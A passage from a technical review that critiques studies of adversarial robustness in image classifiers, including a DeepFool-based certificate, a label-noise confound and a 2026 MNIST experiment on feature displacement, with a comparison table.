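This is the distance to the boundary that DeepFool's rule gives when the false logit is zero. If $w_{truck}$ and $w_{bird}$ have length 1 and the truck's features extend 10 units along $w_{truck}$, then $\tau$ is $10/\sqrt{2}$, or about 7.1. The proof is sound, but $\delta$ is a change to the features, not the pixels. $\tau$ is the $m in the ratio above, and the paper gives no limit on $L$. The certificate therefore doesn't rule out an invisible change to the pixels that moves the features 20 units.

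The experiments fit this reading. Samanta and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. Their method did better than ordinary training on images with added random noise and under a one-step attack with budgets of up to 8/255, but only about as well under 20-step PGD. They acknowledge that the geometry doesn't seem to protect against iterative attacks.

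They report no results for AutoAttack or for an attack aimed at the blocks, so the tests were too weak to establish robustness. Still, plain PGD already removed the advantage, which casts serious doubt on robustness.

Even the gain against one-step attacks may have little to do with distances between classes. The networks in these tests were trained on data with 40% of the labels corrupted, and Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images showed that memorising wrong labels can by itself make a network vulnerable to tiny changes. A method that prevents such memorising would make a network look more robust whether or not it moved the classes farther apart. A test on networks trained with correct labels would separate the two explanations.

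### Feature movement and accuracy in 48 small networks

Robustness may depend on how far features move relative to the distances between images. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured this directly in 48 small networks. Each had two hidden layers, the second with 64 features, and was trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three networks were undefended. The other 45 used adversarial training with one of three one-step attacks, each at five budgets and from three random starts.

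All three attacks compute the gradient once and differ in how they scale it:

- The sign attack moves every pixel value by the full budget.
- The Euclidean attack gives the whole change a fixed length.
- The max-scaled attack shrinks or stretches the gradient until its largest entry equals the budget, so most pixels move by much less.

Ismalej and colleagues measured displacement as the average feature-space distance between an image and its attacked version, divided by the median distance between two natural images. Doubling every feature leaves this ratio unchanged, so it is a better guide than the gap between classes alone. They also measured neighbour recovery, the share of attacked images whose original is among their ten nearest natural images.

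When each network faced the attack it had trained on, the max-scaled networks looked the most robust. At the largest budget, 32/255, they lost 17 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 33 for the sign-trained networks and 40 for the Euclidean-trained ones. But their features were the least stable. Averaged over all three attacks, their displacement rose from 0.095 at 8/255 to 0.153 at 16/255 and 0.233 at 32/255, while neighbour recovery fell from 77% to 55% to 30%. The sign-trained networks had the smallest displacement and the highest recovery.

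The max-scaled networks rank first on accuracy and last on stability, but the sign-trained networks rank ahead of the Euclidean-trained ones on both. The two rankings are therefore not exact opposites, although Ismalej and colleagues describe them as opposite.

The disagreement comes largely from the unequal strength of the attacks. At 8/255, the sign attack changed an image by an average length of 0.67, and the max-scaled attack by only 0.16. The undefended networks lost 23 points of accuracy to the former and less than 6 to the latter. The max-scaled networks were therefore taking a much easier test. When every network faces the sign attack, the two rankings agree:

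| Training, budget of 32/255 | Points lost to own attack | Accuracy under sign attack (%) | Displacement under sign attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign attack | 33 | 53 | 0.21 |
| Euclidean attack | 40 | 49 | about 0.25 |
| Max-scaled attack | 17 | 19 | 0.30 |
| Undefended | – | 4 | 0.41 |

(The Euclidean attack has its own scale, with a length of 2.0 at this level. The displacement in its row is an estimate from the paper's unscaled distances.)

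The experiment is therefore better evidence that defences should be compared under the same attack than that stable features and robustness are unrelated. If anything, the table supports a link. But adversarial training could improve both stability and robustness without one causing the other, and results from single-step attacks on tiny networks are weak evidence of how large networks would perform under PGD or AutoAttack.

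Ismalej and colleagues took their main distance measurements after compressing the 64 features to three dimensions with M-PHATE, which builds a map from a graph of neighbours. The graph links each attacked image to its original, and the strength of that link depends on the distance between them relative to the average for the same network. If all the attacked images in a network moved twice as far from their originals, these links would be exactly as strong as before, so the map can hide some of the movement it is meant to measure.

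The three-dimensional map can also make neighbours look lost when they are not. For the undefended networks under the sign attack at 16/255, neighbour recovery was 25% in the map but 87% in the original features.

The ranking of the defences is less stable in the original features too. The paper measures how far the attacked images as a group shift from the natural ones, using the squared maximum mean discrepancy. Under the sign attack at the largest budget, the shift was largest of the three defences in the max-scaled networks (0.017) and smallest in the sign-trained ones (0.009). Under the Euclidean attack the order was reversed, with 0.0065 for the max-scaled networks and 0.0089 for the sign-trained ones.

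The experiment compares defended networks with undefended ones 45 times, once for each combination of training method, attack and budget. The defended networks never had a larger average displacement in the map, and their cloud of attacked images never shifted farther in the original features.
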